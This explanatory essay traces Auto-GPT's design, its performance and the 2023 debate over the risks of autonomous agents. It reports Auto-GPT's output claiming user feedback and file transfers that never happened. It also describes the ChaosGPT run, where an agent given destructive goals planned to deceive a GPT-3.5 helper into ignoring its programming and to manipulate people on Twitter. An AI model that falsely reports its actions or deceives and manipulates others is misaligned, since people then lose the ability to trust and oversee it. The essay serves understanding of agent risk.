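# Toran Bruce Richards, Auto-GPT and the 2023 debate over autonomous agents

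## How Richards came to build Auto-GPT, and how it worked

Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. The free, open-source program ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop, so that it could work towards a goal through many steps instead of answering one question at a time. Programmers had built similar programs before, but few people outside the field had seen one. By 3 April, it was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to the *Auto-GPT* entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Much of the public argument about the uses and dangers of AI that acts for itself started from this program.

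A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is an AI model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By itself it can only produce text, so it can write out the steps for booking a flight but can't open the airline's website. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from its user, chooses its own steps and acts on them with software tools. To turn a model into an agent, a programmer writes a scaffold, which is ordinary code that supplies a goal, memory and tools and calls the model repeatedly. Auto-GPT was a scaffold that used GPT-4; Richards did not train his own model. The program called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, an interface for other people's software, and OpenAI charged the user for every call.

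A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Much of what a scaffold does follows from these limits. It has to include the goal, the rules and a record of what has happened so far in the text of each new call. In April 2023, Auto-GPT's instructions to the model gave the context limit as about 4,000 words, which a few web pages would fill.

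### From games to GPT-4

Richards came to AI from video games. In a 2024 interview, OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*, he recalled that he had meant to study astrophysics until he came across a post from SpaceX. It advised people who loved physics and computers and wanted to work in space to study games development rather than software engineering, because games rely heavily on mathematics for graphics and physics for simulation. He took the advice and arrived at university knowing nothing about programming. He graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier in 2020, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Toran Bruce Richards*. His early projects included a gravitational simulation, *Orbits: The Sandbox*, and a virtual-reality game, *Memory Thief*.

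He also ran a small business that sold game technology to clients outside the games industry. Richards says this was after university, while ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* dates his studio, Significant Gravitas, to 2018. Its clients included governmental ecological centres and defence contractors, who wanted detailed real-time simulations. He found the work fulfilling at times but thought its reach was too small. Then OpenAI released its Davinci model, a forerunner of GPT-4, and he began building things with it, picking up each new technique as it appeared.

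Richards told OpenUK that he wanted AI that could "do things" rather than predict the next word in a sentence. He believed that a language model's next-word prediction was a reasonable imitation of a single "thought", and that ordinary programming techniques, especially those from games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind". He was recalling this in 2024, but the README (the page of instructions that accompanies a program's code) for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* from the second half of April 2023 already describes a program that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'".

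Richards did not say which game techniques he meant. The most likely is the game loop, the code at the centre of a video game that reads the player's input, updates the world and draws the result many times a second. Auto-GPT is built around the same kind of loop, with a call to GPT-4 in the middle. The comparison with a mind is looser because a model, unlike a person, keeps no memory of its outputs unless the program saves them.

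Richards first had a modest job in mind, a daily email of AI news, but the early prompts in the project's repository are more ambitious. They describe the model as "Entrepreneur-GTP" (the misspelling is in the original), an AI that runs businesses with the sole goal of increasing its net worth, and one draft started with a balance of $100. Know Your Meme dates the first version to 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it is the only source for that date. Richards thinks it unfair to say that he built the program in a month, because it drew on many earlier projects.

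By the public release, Richards had made Auto-GPT general-purpose. On 30 March he wrote on Twitter, "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* described an early demonstration in which the program looked up upcoming events, chose Earth Day and wrote a recipe for it.

### One turn of the loop

The user started Auto-GPT from a command line and gave the AI a name, a role and up to five goals. A user who entered nothing got the default AI, Entrepreneur-GPT, which was told to increase its net worth, grow its Twitter account and manage several businesses. The program saved the answers in a settings file so later runs could reuse them.

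Auto-GPT assembled a prompt from these answers. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the full text, which a user captured on 18 April. The prompt opens with the name and role and an instruction to make decisions without the user's help. The goals come next, followed by four constraints (one is the 4,000-word memory limit, with advice to save anything important to files immediately) and nineteen numbered commands. These let the model search Google, open a web page to answer a question, run code, generate an image, and read, write, append to, search for and delete files. It could also declare the task complete or do nothing. The prompt then lists some standards of conduct, including "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient." All of this is in English, or close to it. The scaffold could not force the model to keep to the listed commands, only include instructions in the prompt and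 reject replies it could not parse.

The prompt also required the model to reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can parse. Under "thoughts" the model wrote an idea, its reasoning, a short bulleted plan, a criticism of itself and a sentence to speak to the user. Under "command" it named one command and filled in the details, such as the words to search for. Auto-GPT included the thoughts in the input to later calls, so the model had a written plan to continue from.

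Then the program stopped and waited. According to the 9 April version of the README, *Auto-GPT*, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action for the program to continue. A few weeks later, the user could type "y" to approve one command, "y -5" to approve five in advance, or "n" to end the run. Any other input went to the model as feedback.

Once the user agreed, the scaffold carried out the command. A search returned a list of results. To read a web page, the model supplied its address and a question, and the program returned an answer drawn from the page's text. In *Auto-GPT*, for instance, Corin (2023) wanted something to cook that night, and the model chose a page on the Food Network's site and attached the question "Find a simple and healthy recipe". The model could also hand simple jobs to helpers, which were separate conversations with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model. The main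 model gave each helper a name, a task and a prompt, and received its answer like any other result. GPT-3.5 also summarised files.

The program then added the result to its memory, which took two forms. It copied the recent exchange into the next prompt unchanged. For older material, it turned the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together, and stored it. Before the next call, it looked up the stored steps closest to the current situation and pasted them into the prompt below the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". According to the README of 9 April, this required an account with Pinecone, a commercial database for embeddings. Later versions kept the memories in a file on the user's own machine by default, which was probably enough for most users. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a Latent Space essay from that April,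 questioned why people were using Pinecone "to store like 10 things in memory".

Early versions of the Python code were cruder. In one, the line meant to trim the conversation to fit the context window would in practice have trimmed nothing, because it subtracted the prompt's length in characters from a limit in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and used the result as a number of messages.

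Once it had the result, the program built a new prompt and called GPT-4 again. This cycle repeated until the user stopped it or the model issued the command that marked the task as finished.

On 1 April, two days after the release, Richards added code execution, so Auto-GPT could now write and run Python scripts. He wrote on Twitter that this "allows it to recursively debug, develop and self-improve". His demonstration was more modest than that claim. According to Digital Trends, the program read a small mathematics library, evaluated it and decided to add tests. The tests revealed a misspelling of "radius", which Auto-GPT corrected before running the tests again and marking the task complete. This was real debugging, and running the code gave the model an outside check on its work, which most of its other commands did not. The process improved a file of code but did not change GPT-4 itself.

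### A run from the project's own log

The repository contains a record of an early run under the title *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*. The goals were to increase net worth and to develop and manage businesses, and long-term memory was empty at the start. The model's first command was a Google search for "simple and profitable online business ideas", which returned three results from Business News Daily and Shopify. The second command returned a one-paragraph summary of the first result, an article listing eighteen ideas, from virtual assistance to affiliate marketing (earning commission on other firms' sales). The third saved five of these ideas to long-term memory. The next prompt was identical to the first, except that the five ideas appeared at the bottom under "LONG TERM MEMORY".

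On the fourth turn the model gave the command "Evaluate and select ideas", which did not exist, and got an error message. It then acknowledged the problem and wrote that it would use its own reasoning to choose, but it gave no command. After another prompt, it started a helper with instructions to pick the best of the ideas in long-term memory. The helper's prompt did not include the ideas, but the helper still returned "Blogging with affiliate marketing." The model saved this as the chosen business, gave another command that did not exist, got another error, and started a second helper, which produced ten steps of general advice on running a blog.

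The loop could recover from a mistake because the error message went into the next prompt and the model took a different route. It could also continue past an empty step. Somebody probably typed the program's side of this log by hand. The wording of the error message changes between the two occasions, and the search function in an early version of the code prints a line announcing a search without performing one. Richards seems to have been testing whether the model could stick to its role before he had finished writing the program.

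*Explain Auto-GPT*, a guide to version 0.2.1, shows the same pattern in a run of the released program. The AI's only goal was to search for news about GPT-4. The program searched Google. On the next turn, the model proposed saving eight links in a file, gpt4_news.txt, and the program waited for the user to enter "y". The model's stated reason was that an AI with a short-term memory should save important information to files, which closely repeated a constraint in the prompt. The model's thoughts steered its actions only loosely, since its plan suggested putting a timestamp in the file name but the command that followed had none.

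### Continuous mode

By default, then, a person approved the model's commands before the scaffold carried them out. Starting the program with the option "--continuous" removed this step. The scaffold then carried out each command as soon as the model gave it, until the task was finished or the user pressed Ctrl+C. The README of 9 April advised against the setting because it "is potentially dangerous and may cause your AI to run forever" or do things the user would not normally authorise.

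Nothing else in the program had to change for this. The prompt already included an instruction to work without user assistance, so the model behaved as if it were alone in either mode, and the approval step was in the code around it. A user who typed "y" without reading was running much the same program as one who had turned approval off. The range of commands also grew. On 30 March they were mostly for searching and handling files. By 18 April they included running any non-interactive shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), and a later README recommended a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) for work that needed high security.

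Otherwise the README was modest. It listed as limitations that Auto-GPT was "just an experiment", that it was expensive to run, and that it might not perform well in complex business settings. It added, "In fact, if it actually does, please share your results!"

### Known parts and new ones

Very little in this design was new. Its closest ancestor is ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. LangChain, the maker of a popular toolkit for building on language models, described ReAct's steps in April 2023. The user gives a task, and the model writes a thought, then an action and its input. The program carries out the action and returns an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Auto-GPT uses the same loop but has the model fill in more fields. Other groups had been working on related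 problems, and the *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) lists Richards's program alongside Toolformer, a model that Meta trained to use tools, and Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own output.

Auto-GPT's self-criticism resembles Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in March 2023. A Reflexion agent attempts a task, gets a signal that it has succeeded or failed, and writes a note on what went wrong to use in its next attempt. According to Latent Space, the method considerably raised GPT-4's benchmark scores. Auto-GPT's version was weaker because the model wrote the criticism in the same reply as the plan, before it had any results to assess. In the published logs, the criticism consists mostly of reminders to be careful.

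BabyAGI appeared at about the same time, on 2 April. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Auto-GPT's model chose one next action at a time, whereas BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. One call to the model carried out the first task, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. LangChain's developers thought this kind of planning might help on long jobs, because they had seen step-by-step agents forget their original objective after a few steps, though they called the evidence anecdotal. BabyAGI had under 150 lines of code, against Auto-GPT's 7,300, and Nakajima's original version, unlike Auto-GPT, could not act on its answers.

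Kahn reported that such programs connected GPT-4 to LangChain's toolkit. Latent Space wrote that neither of the two projects used it. Latent Space is more likely to be right, because LangChain's post describes copying parts of both projects into the toolkit after they appeared.

LangChain found two things new in Auto-GPT. Its goals were open-ended and could keep it running indefinitely, whereas earlier agents mostly answered a question or finished a defined task. Because a long run produced too many steps to send to the model on every call, as earlier agents had done, Auto-GPT searched its past steps and retrieved only the relevant ones. LangChain already had the same kind of memory for conversations with users. Latent Space saw no advance in machine learning in either project, only existing models and prompt patterns in an endless loop. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described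 the approach on 2 April much as Richards had, but compared it to a computer rather than the mind: "1 GPT call is just like 1 instruction on a computer." On that view, Richards had written one of the first programs for a new kind of computer. Anyone with an OpenAI account who was willing to use a command line could run it.

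## What happened when people used Auto-GPT, and why later agents did better

Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars, or public bookmarks, on GitHub on 21 April 2023, about three weeks after its release, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. By then it had more stars than the Go programming language or Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run their servers. A few days earlier, VentureBeat had put the count at 82,000, already ahead of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. BabyAGI had 12,000. AgentGPT, a similar agent that ran in a web browser rather than from the command line, opened on 8 April and had over 280,000 users nine days later, although it could not yet browse the web.

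Stars measure curiosity, since anyone can give one without running the program. Much of the praise that month was also about what such programs would become. On 2 April Andrej Karpathy called them the "next frontier of prompt engineering", and much of the coverage seems to have repeated the phrase. His cautions were repeated less often, though Latent Space quoted one, that models are "completely unaware of their own strengths and limitations". Karpathy wrote that a model does not allow for its finite context window or its poor mental arithmetic, and that an unlucky output can derail it. In a talk at Microsoft's Build conference in May, he said that Auto-GPT was inspiring but did not work very well yet. He advised against using it in practical applications and recommended assistants that work alongside a person.

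Some people went further and saw Auto-GPT as the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that such programs "may fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". He expected them to raise the model's effective intelligence "dramatically" and to fill the internet with bots within a year. But he also called the existing programs limited and error-prone, and labelled his post a prediction of near-future progress. Kahn wrote in Fortune that AGI did not exist yet.

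The claim that Auto-GPT could improve itself had less evidence. Auto-GPT never changed GPT-4 itself, though Analytics India Magazine described it as a "self learning model", and Richards's demonstration had ended with one corrected misspelling. Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, called Auto-GPT "a fun experiment" and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked".

### What users got

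A reviewer at Tom's Hardware, a computing site, spent a couple of weeks with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and could not find "a single practical use case" that either did well. In the best session, the reviewer asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an imaginary firm, with a privacy policy saying that the firm collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the program had produced three HTML files. But the privacy policy listed personal data that the firm would collect, and the home page praised an invented team of experienced developers.

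Auto-GPT also produced reports of actions it had no means of taking. While it was writing a tutorial on the Windows 11 Start menu, its output included a plan to test the text on a sample of users, which the reviewer approved out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the output described the tutorial as refined "based on the feedback received", though the text had barely changed. In the website session, its output referred to successful file transfers, although the reviewer had given it no login for any server. Such false reports did more harm in an agent than in a chatbot because they became part of the record the model used to choose its next step.

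Users could type feedback instead of approving a step, so the reviewer was too harsh in saying they had no chance to intervene until the whole job was done. But the program never prompted users to say what they wanted, whereas a human web designer would have asked. BabyAGI had a different fault. When asked for five tutorials, it wrote one, rewrote its task list and started the first tutorial again. It would probably have continued until the account ran out of credit.

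Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* (2023) that the program had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing". He conceded that this was "not quite fair", since some people found the program a quick way to do market research. But the favourable reports mostly described things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could already do with a little more prompting. Auto-GPT strayed from its tasks, fell into loops and left work half-finished. Mowshowitz was most struck by how few users posted any results.

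He expected this to change soon, because loops looked easy to fix and nobody had tried the obvious remedies for distraction. He thought better memory, planning and monitoring would come "even with zero fundamental innovations". Latent Space was more doubtful about planning. It cited a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 that called planning a notable weakness, and concluded that reliable agents would probably need better models. The two forecasts differ on how much of the trouble lay in the scaffold and how much in the model, which later evidence can help to settle.

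### A test with scores

Yang, Yue and He published some early evidence in June 2023 in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*. They ran several models in an Auto-GPT-style loop and scored them in two simulated environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million Amazon products. The agent receives a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a given size, and succeeds only if it buys an item with the right attributes, options and price. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The study used 50 shopping requests and 134 household games. For comparison, they also tested small models trained to imitate correct examples of each task.

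The researchers also tried a second opinion. At each step the scaffold showed the language model what the small trained model would do next, and told it to use the suggestion as a reference but make its own judgement. These are the success rates:

| Model in the loop | WebShop, alone | WebShop, one suggestion | WebShop, five suggestions | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
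| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 32% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 22% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 23% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna | 0% | – | – | 0% | – |
| Small trained model, no loop | 22.7% | – | – | 30.6% | – |

On WebShop, GPT-4 beat the small trained model by less than one request in fifty. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of cases, and about a third of those purchases were right. On ALFWorld its lead was clearer, 65 games to 41, even though the study allowed it fewer steps. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not format its replies as required.

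The second opinion helped all three working models on WebShop. Claude and GPT-3.5 scored roughly the same as the small trained model, so they may simply have been following its suggestions. GPT-4's result is more interesting because it beat both its score without suggestions and the small model's score, but the gain is four purchases in fifty and could be partly luck. Random suggestions halved GPT-3.5's score. On ALFWorld's household games, GPT-4 won four more games out of 134 with the suggestions, while GPT-3.5 did worse. Yang and colleagues call the improvement significant, which seems generous for ALFWorld.

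The study's setup differed from the Auto-GPT that people downloaded. The researchers gave the models a short list of actions, with one to three worked examples for each, because instructions without examples had produced poor results. Every task also had a definite end. Auto-GPT's users ran it on the open web with goals like "increase net worth", so these scores probably overstate how well the released program worked. The scores are better evidence about the models, since success on the household games ranged from zero to nearly half in much the same loop, depending on which model the researchers used.

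### Fifty steps

A model that handles most single steps well can still fail nearly every long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and any failure ruins the whole job. The chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance rises to 61%, and at 99.9% it reaches 95%. Small gains in reliability per step therefore let an agent complete much longer jobs.

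Auto-GPT's success rate per step may have been well below 95%. Daniel Jeffries, a former executive at Stability AI, told VentureBeat that it failed "15-30% of the time in reasoning", though he did not say how he had measured this. Even if each step failed only 15% of the time, a ten-step job would succeed about one time in five. But an agent that notices an error can try another route, as the model in Richards's early log did, so a failed step wastes time and money but doesn't always ruin the job.

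A similar calculation illustrates the cost. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens for the standard GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. A call with 7,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, which nearly filled the 8,192-token context window, cost about 26 cents, and 50 such calls cost about $12.75. Input accounted for almost nine-tenths of that, because the scaffold had to resend the instructions and the record at every step. With about an 8% chance of success, and if every attempt ran all 50 calls, one finished job would cost about $165 on average. The reviewer at Tom's Hardware mentioned only part of a penny per request, which fits GPT-3.5, whose input cost a fifteenth as much.

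### What changed in the models

After OpenAI's o1 and other "reasoning" models appeared, Herd returned to his 2023 post and wrote that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected". One reason was that step-by-step thinking had not worked as well by default as he had assumed. People rarely write down all their reasoning, so their text contains too little of it for a model to learn from. He had also not expected web pages to be such an obstacle. Their code is often messy, and developers spent their time working around failures to read it until companies gave agents vision, which let them look at the page as a person would. His examples were Anthropic's computer-use feature for Claude and Google DeepMind's Mariner. He added that companies had been more interested in building better models than better agents.

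Reinforcement learning dealt with the reasoning problem. In the version that mattered most here, a model attempts a problem many times and an ordinary program checks each result, such as by comparing a number or running tests on code. Training then makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely, so the model can pick up any habit that helps it succeed, including habits nobody wrote down for it to copy. Auto-GPT's prompt required a plan and a self-criticism at every step, but no one had trained GPT-4 on whether its criticisms in that loop helped it complete the task.

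Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, largely credits the change in outlook to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 paper of January 2025 showed that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning-like behaviour. By the end of that year Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), was describing training on checkable rewards as a new standard stage in making a model. He wrote that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go "back and forth to figure things out". He added that the method gave so much capability for the money that companies used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

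Memory also became less of a problem. Probably Dance's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose context window held 8,192 tokens, the same as the standard GPT-4 of 2023. Its successor, Llama 3.1, held 128,000. A window sixteen times as large lets an agent keep the full record of a moderately long job in the model's context, whereas Auto-GPT had to fetch fragments from a database that might not be relevant. The essay also describes models that search the web for facts they lack and write small Python programs to do arithmetic. Auto-GPT had both tools within days of its release, but GPT-4 often used them badly.

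### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, with length estimated as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

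METR estimates that the original GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, which explains much of Auto-GPT's poor performance in the spring of 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

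METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about 600 times GPT-4's horizon of four minutes.

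That ratio does not measure how much more capable the models are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth thus required little improvement in capability, but this does not explain the growth from hours to days.

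A bigger qualification is that models do poorly on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. This is true of choosing and running a business, the job Auto-GPT attempted by default.

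### How much the scaffold still matters

Better models account for most of the improvement on tasks with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1, so better scaffolding cannot explain much of the rise in its original results. When METR changed both its tasks and its testing software in January 2026, most estimates stayed within their earlier ranges (METR 2026). The 2025 paper attributes the longer time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Latent Space was closer to the truth about this than Mowshowitz, though he was right that the failures of April 2023 would not last.

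None of these tests ran a model without a scaffold, and a model still needs one to act. The scaffold also determines what the agent can access, and that access is much of the appeal of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through the technology industry in early 2026. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) describes how users connect OpenClaw to their own applications, where it manages calendars, shops online, reads files, and sends emails and WhatsApp messages. OpenClaw clearly resembles Auto-GPT, but it arrived when models could carry out much longer jobs, and people give it instructions by text message, whereas Auto-GPT's users approved steps at a command line.

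Karpathy's own habits changed just as quickly. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern because "they just don't work", and that fixing this would take about a decade. By December he was leaving 80% of his coding to an agent, and in March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since. An agent he built at home now controls the lights, heating and pool, and messages him when a delivery van arrives. According to Willison (2026), he regards such "Claws" as a new layer on top of agents that adds scheduling and persistence. However, he wrote that he was "a bit sus'd" about giving OpenClaw itself unrestricted access to his computer.

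## ChaosGPT and the argument over the risks of agents

Less than a week after Auto-GPT's release, an anonymous user gave a modified copy of it five goals: to wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. The user called it ChaosGPT, ran it in continuous mode, so nobody had to approve its commands, and posted a video of the run on YouTube. The user also told the model to play a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

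The program began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and that the model proposed tweeting about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a GPT-3.5 helper to do more research, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The model then wrote a plan to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming. When that failed, the program went back to Google. By then ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

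Harrison Dupré reported in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* that a second video showed a change of plan. The generated text went through the five goals and selected manipulation because it needed only the resources already available, which in practice meant a Twitter account. The plan was to read the replies to earlier tweets, answer them and look up manipulation techniques. Its self-criticism included advice to keep the methods legal. By then the account had about 10,000 followers and the replies were mostly derision, but ChaosGPT had no other known effect.

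ChaosGPT is poor evidence of what a language model would pursue on its own, since a person gave it both its goals and the role of villain. The helper's refusal is more informative. The Decoder reported that the whole program ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model wrote the plan to destroy humanity and refused to help with it, probably because the prompts differed. ChaosGPT does show that someone would give an agent such an order within days of being able to, and that OpenAI's safety training did not reliably prevent the model from complying.

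On AI safety forums, some commenters wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted. They thought that telling even a weak agent to kill everyone should be off limits, and they didn't want the public to learn to laugh at it. Others welcomed the publicity. They argued that the model was too weak to do any harm and that the video might reach people whom essays on AI risk had not persuaded.

### Weak agents now or strong ones later

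Mowshowitz thought ChaosGPT at least partly answered why an AI would want to destroy humanity: people would tell it to. Yet he also thought the arrival of Auto-GPT was good. He would have preferred that people only ask powerful models questions and never turn them into agents, but anyone can write a scaffold, and people had just shown that they would. He argued that if agents are coming anyway, it is better to build them while models are weak. Otherwise model ability builds up unused until somebody writes the scaffold, and the first agents the world encounters are very capable. He called this build-up an "agent overhang". Agents that improve gradually should fail in small ways first, and those failures would act as "fire alarms".

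He therefore wanted people to measure how much damage agents could do at every stage, for instance by putting one in an online game and seeing whether it took over the game's world. Even this test was risky, because an agent that could win by persuading human players might also influence them outside the game.

One weakness of the argument is that early agents attract money and talent, which makes strong agents arrive sooner. Mowshowitz expected growing economic pressure to give agents more authority. A bigger weakness is that the warnings from gradual progress make people safer only if people act on them, and he was not confident that they would. He predicted that evaluators would find behaviour in a future model that everyone had previously considered disqualifying, and that the company would add some safeguards, relax its standards and release the model anyway.

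### Plans in plain English

Herd was more frightened by the same events, and in one respect more hopeful. ChaosGPT gave him what he described as his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity. Herd wrote that it was too stupid to get far, but that every better model and scaffold would make its successors smarter, and anybody could run one. This made alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, much more urgent. He thought defence was harder than attack, and concluded that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, "including breaking all encryption". Commenters objected that this would wreck the security of the internet without solving the problem.

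He was hopeful because agents of this kind take their goals in English and reason in English, so people can read what they are planning. He did not think this solved alignment, because an agent could still misread its goal or lose it among its subgoals, and its behaviour could drift if it kept learning.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a stronger claim: agents like Auto-GPT substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. They considered catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI and set aside deliberate misuse, so their argument doesn't cover ChaosGPT. They compared language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which often learn the wrong thing. In one case, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets without finishing. In another,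 an AI trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. They argued that a language agent avoids both mistakes because its user can write "Try to win the race", and the model has enough common sense to interpret that correctly. The scaffold also stores the agent's goals and plans as sentences, so a person, or a less capable AI, can spot a dangerous plan and stop it.

To illustrate the effect, they started from estimates by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who had broken the risk into steps. Each probability assumes that AGI arrives and that the steps above it hold.

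| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two sets of reductions give answers that differ by a factor of nearly forty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions as illustrations rather than measuring them, so the table shows how the argument works, not how large the risk is. They judged the overall reduction to be roughly tenfold.

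The main objection is that readable plans help only if they reflect what causes the agent's actions. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, biased prompts pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude towards wrong answers, and the models justified those answers without ever mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give an agent such prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

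They also argued that the model inside an agent could hardly scheme, because nobody tells it that its outputs control anything. That is not true of Auto-GPT, one of their own examples, whose prompt listed the commands the model could issue. They recommended building language agents instead of training agents by reinforcement learning, but companies have since combined the two, so an agent can now have a goal written in plain English as well as habits from training that nobody wrote down.

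### Constantin's doubts

The writer Sarah Constantin denied in *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (2023) that programs like Auto-GPT were agents in the dangerous sense. She agreed that a powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's existence and be very difficult to stop, but argued that it would need to understand cause and effect and to keep the same goals when its picture of the world changed. She thought existing models could do neither, and did not expect dangerous systems in the 2020s or, probably, the 2030s. On this view, an improved Auto-GPT might do a lot of routine work, much as people do on autopilot, but would not be able to surprise anyone.

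Mowshowitz doubted that goals of this kind were so mysterious. He expected that years of tinkering with scaffolds would make an agent's goals about as stable as a person's, and he could not see how a good model of the world could leave out causes. He was most confident that Constantin was wrong to think there was little money in solving these problems. Some commenters objected instead that if alignment is as hard as she conceded, a delay of ten or twenty years is not much comfort.

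Constantin later wrote, in *Rethinking AI*, that she no longer stood by the post as written and now expected the industry to build real minds sooner or later. She said she had underrated how strongly a large reward selects for people who can get something done. She still thought the models of the time lacked some part of agency, perhaps an awareness of their own existence, that they would need in order to protect themselves and gather resources reliably.

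### Bengio, misuse and prompt injection

In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. The essay cites Auto-GPT to show that people can turn language models, which have little or no agency of their own, into goal-driven systems. Bengio argues that machines can reach human-level intelligence because brains are biological machines, and that they would then surpass it because computers can copy themselves and share what they learn. He warns that a superintelligent system whose goals did not guarantee human well-being could do catastrophic harm. Once the recipe for such a system is public, he argues, one "genocidal human" is enough to cause that harm. Others might cause it by accident, for example by asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm.

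Bengio stressed that no such system existed yet. As a start, he proposed banning autonomy for AI systems more powerful than about GPT-4, through national laws and international treaties. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because scaffolds can be as short as BabyAGI. A government cannot realistically keep people from writing them, so it would have to control access to the models instead. Access is easier to control when a model runs on a company's servers than when anyone can download it, because the company can cut off a user like ChaosGPT's author. No such ban took effect, and companies now sell agents built on much stronger models.

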